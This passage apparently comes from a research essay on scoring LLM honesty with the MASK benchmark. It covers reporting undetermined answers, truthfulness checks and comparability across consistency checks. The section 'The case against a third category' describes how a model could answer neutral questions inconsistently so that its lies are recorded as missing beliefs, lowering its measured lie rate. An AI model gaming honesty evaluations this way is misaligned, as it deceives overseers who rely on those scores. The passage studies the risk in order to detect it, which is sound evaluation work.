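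Reporting the undetermined share separately is more informative. Readers who know that M's results are 60, 15 and 25 can calculate its lie rate under each rule, and they can see from N's results that it seldom has a determinate belief. Ren and colleagues partly do this by publishing separate rates for honest answers and lies. It would be better to separate evasions from missing beliefs too, since a model that declines to answer has misled nobody, while a model with no belief may have confidently said something false.

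Researchers can also score truthfulness by checking the answers against the facts. This measures how often users will be misinformed, which the undetermined share does not. If 5 of M's 25 undetermined answers are false, and 49 of N's 70, then N's 10 per cent lie rate leaves out 49 false statements.

*Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know II* (2026) proposes a measure that could be useful here because it doesn't require researchers to know what a model believes. It assesses whether the model holds back when it should, whether it avoids flat assertions that are false, and whether its stated confidence matches how often it is right. These three parts are more useful separately than as one score, in which a model could offset false assertions by holding back on other questions.

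The best default is to publish the separate counts, along with the number of false statements in each group. A range is a reasonable summary when there is room for only one result. Measuring truthfulness alone would be enough for deciding whether to rely on the answers, but it can't distinguish a model that is often mistaken from one that gives false answers when they would benefit it.

### The case against a third category

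A separate category for undetermined answers could hide lies. A model could answer neutral questions inconsistently to avoid detection, and MASK would then record "no belief" instead of a lie. Suppose M did this on 10 of the 15 questions where it lied, without changing its answers under pressure. Its recorded lies would fall from 15 to 5 and its undetermined answers would rise from 25 to 35, while the other 60 results stayed the same. Its lie rate would fall from 15 to 5 per cent if undetermined answers count as non-lies, or from 20 to about 8 per cent if researchers exclude them.

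If developers trained a model to get a good score, training could favour inconsistent answers because they lower the lie rate, even if the model never planned this. *Telling FIBS* gives an example of a model that answers the same politically sensitive question truthfully on one attempt and falsely on another. If its answers to neutral questions varied like this, MASK would record "no belief", even if the model knew the truth each time.

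One reply is that deliberate inconsistency is not in-between belief. If a model believes* the museum is open and varies its answers to conceal this, its motive is an excusing condition. The test has misclassified the model, so researchers need a better one. They could look for the belief in tasks where the model has no reason to hide it, as Cooney and colleagues did with the French translation. They could also compare topics on which the model has something to gain with similar topics on which it doesn't. If the model's answers were inconsistent only when it had something to gain, researchers would have reason to suspect a strategy.

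These checks won't catch a model that conceals its belief everywhere. Smith and colleagues point out that questioning may be unreliable if a model keeps up a lie, and that a belief found in one context may not carry over to another. Cooney and colleagues argue that proving a model has a hidden belief is a kind of lie detection, so researchers can build tests only from lies they can already detect in some setting. Removing the third category wouldn't solve this problem, because researchers would then have to assign the model a belief some other way, such as by taking its most frequent answer, and a model that could manipulate its answers could manipulate that too. Publishing the undetermined share at least makes the manipulation easier to notice. In M's case, the undetermined share would rise from 25 to 35 per cent, while the rate that counts every undetermined answer as a lie would stay at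 40 per cent.

The third category also makes results harder to compare, because its size depends on how strict the consistency check is. A model that gives the same answer 95 per cent of the time will pass a check with three repetitions about 86 per cent of the time, but will pass a check with ten only about 60 per cent of the time. The names of the scores can also be confusing. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports a MASK score of 53.6 per cent for Llama 3.3 70B and describes it as the fraction of honest answers. Ren and colleagues found that the same model was explicitly honest only 24.7 per cent of the time but did not lie 55.1 per cent of the time, so the 53.6 per cent probably includes evasions and missing beliefs.

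Forcing every answer into one of two categories would give each model a single number, but M could rank above or below N depending on how the answers were sorted. Researchers can make results more comparable by stating which consistency check they used and publishing the count in each category. They can also compare two models on only the questions where both have a determinate belief. M and N would share at most 30 such questions, too few for a firm conclusion. With 10 lies in 30 answers, the 95 per cent confidence interval for N's lie rate is about 19 to 51 per cent.
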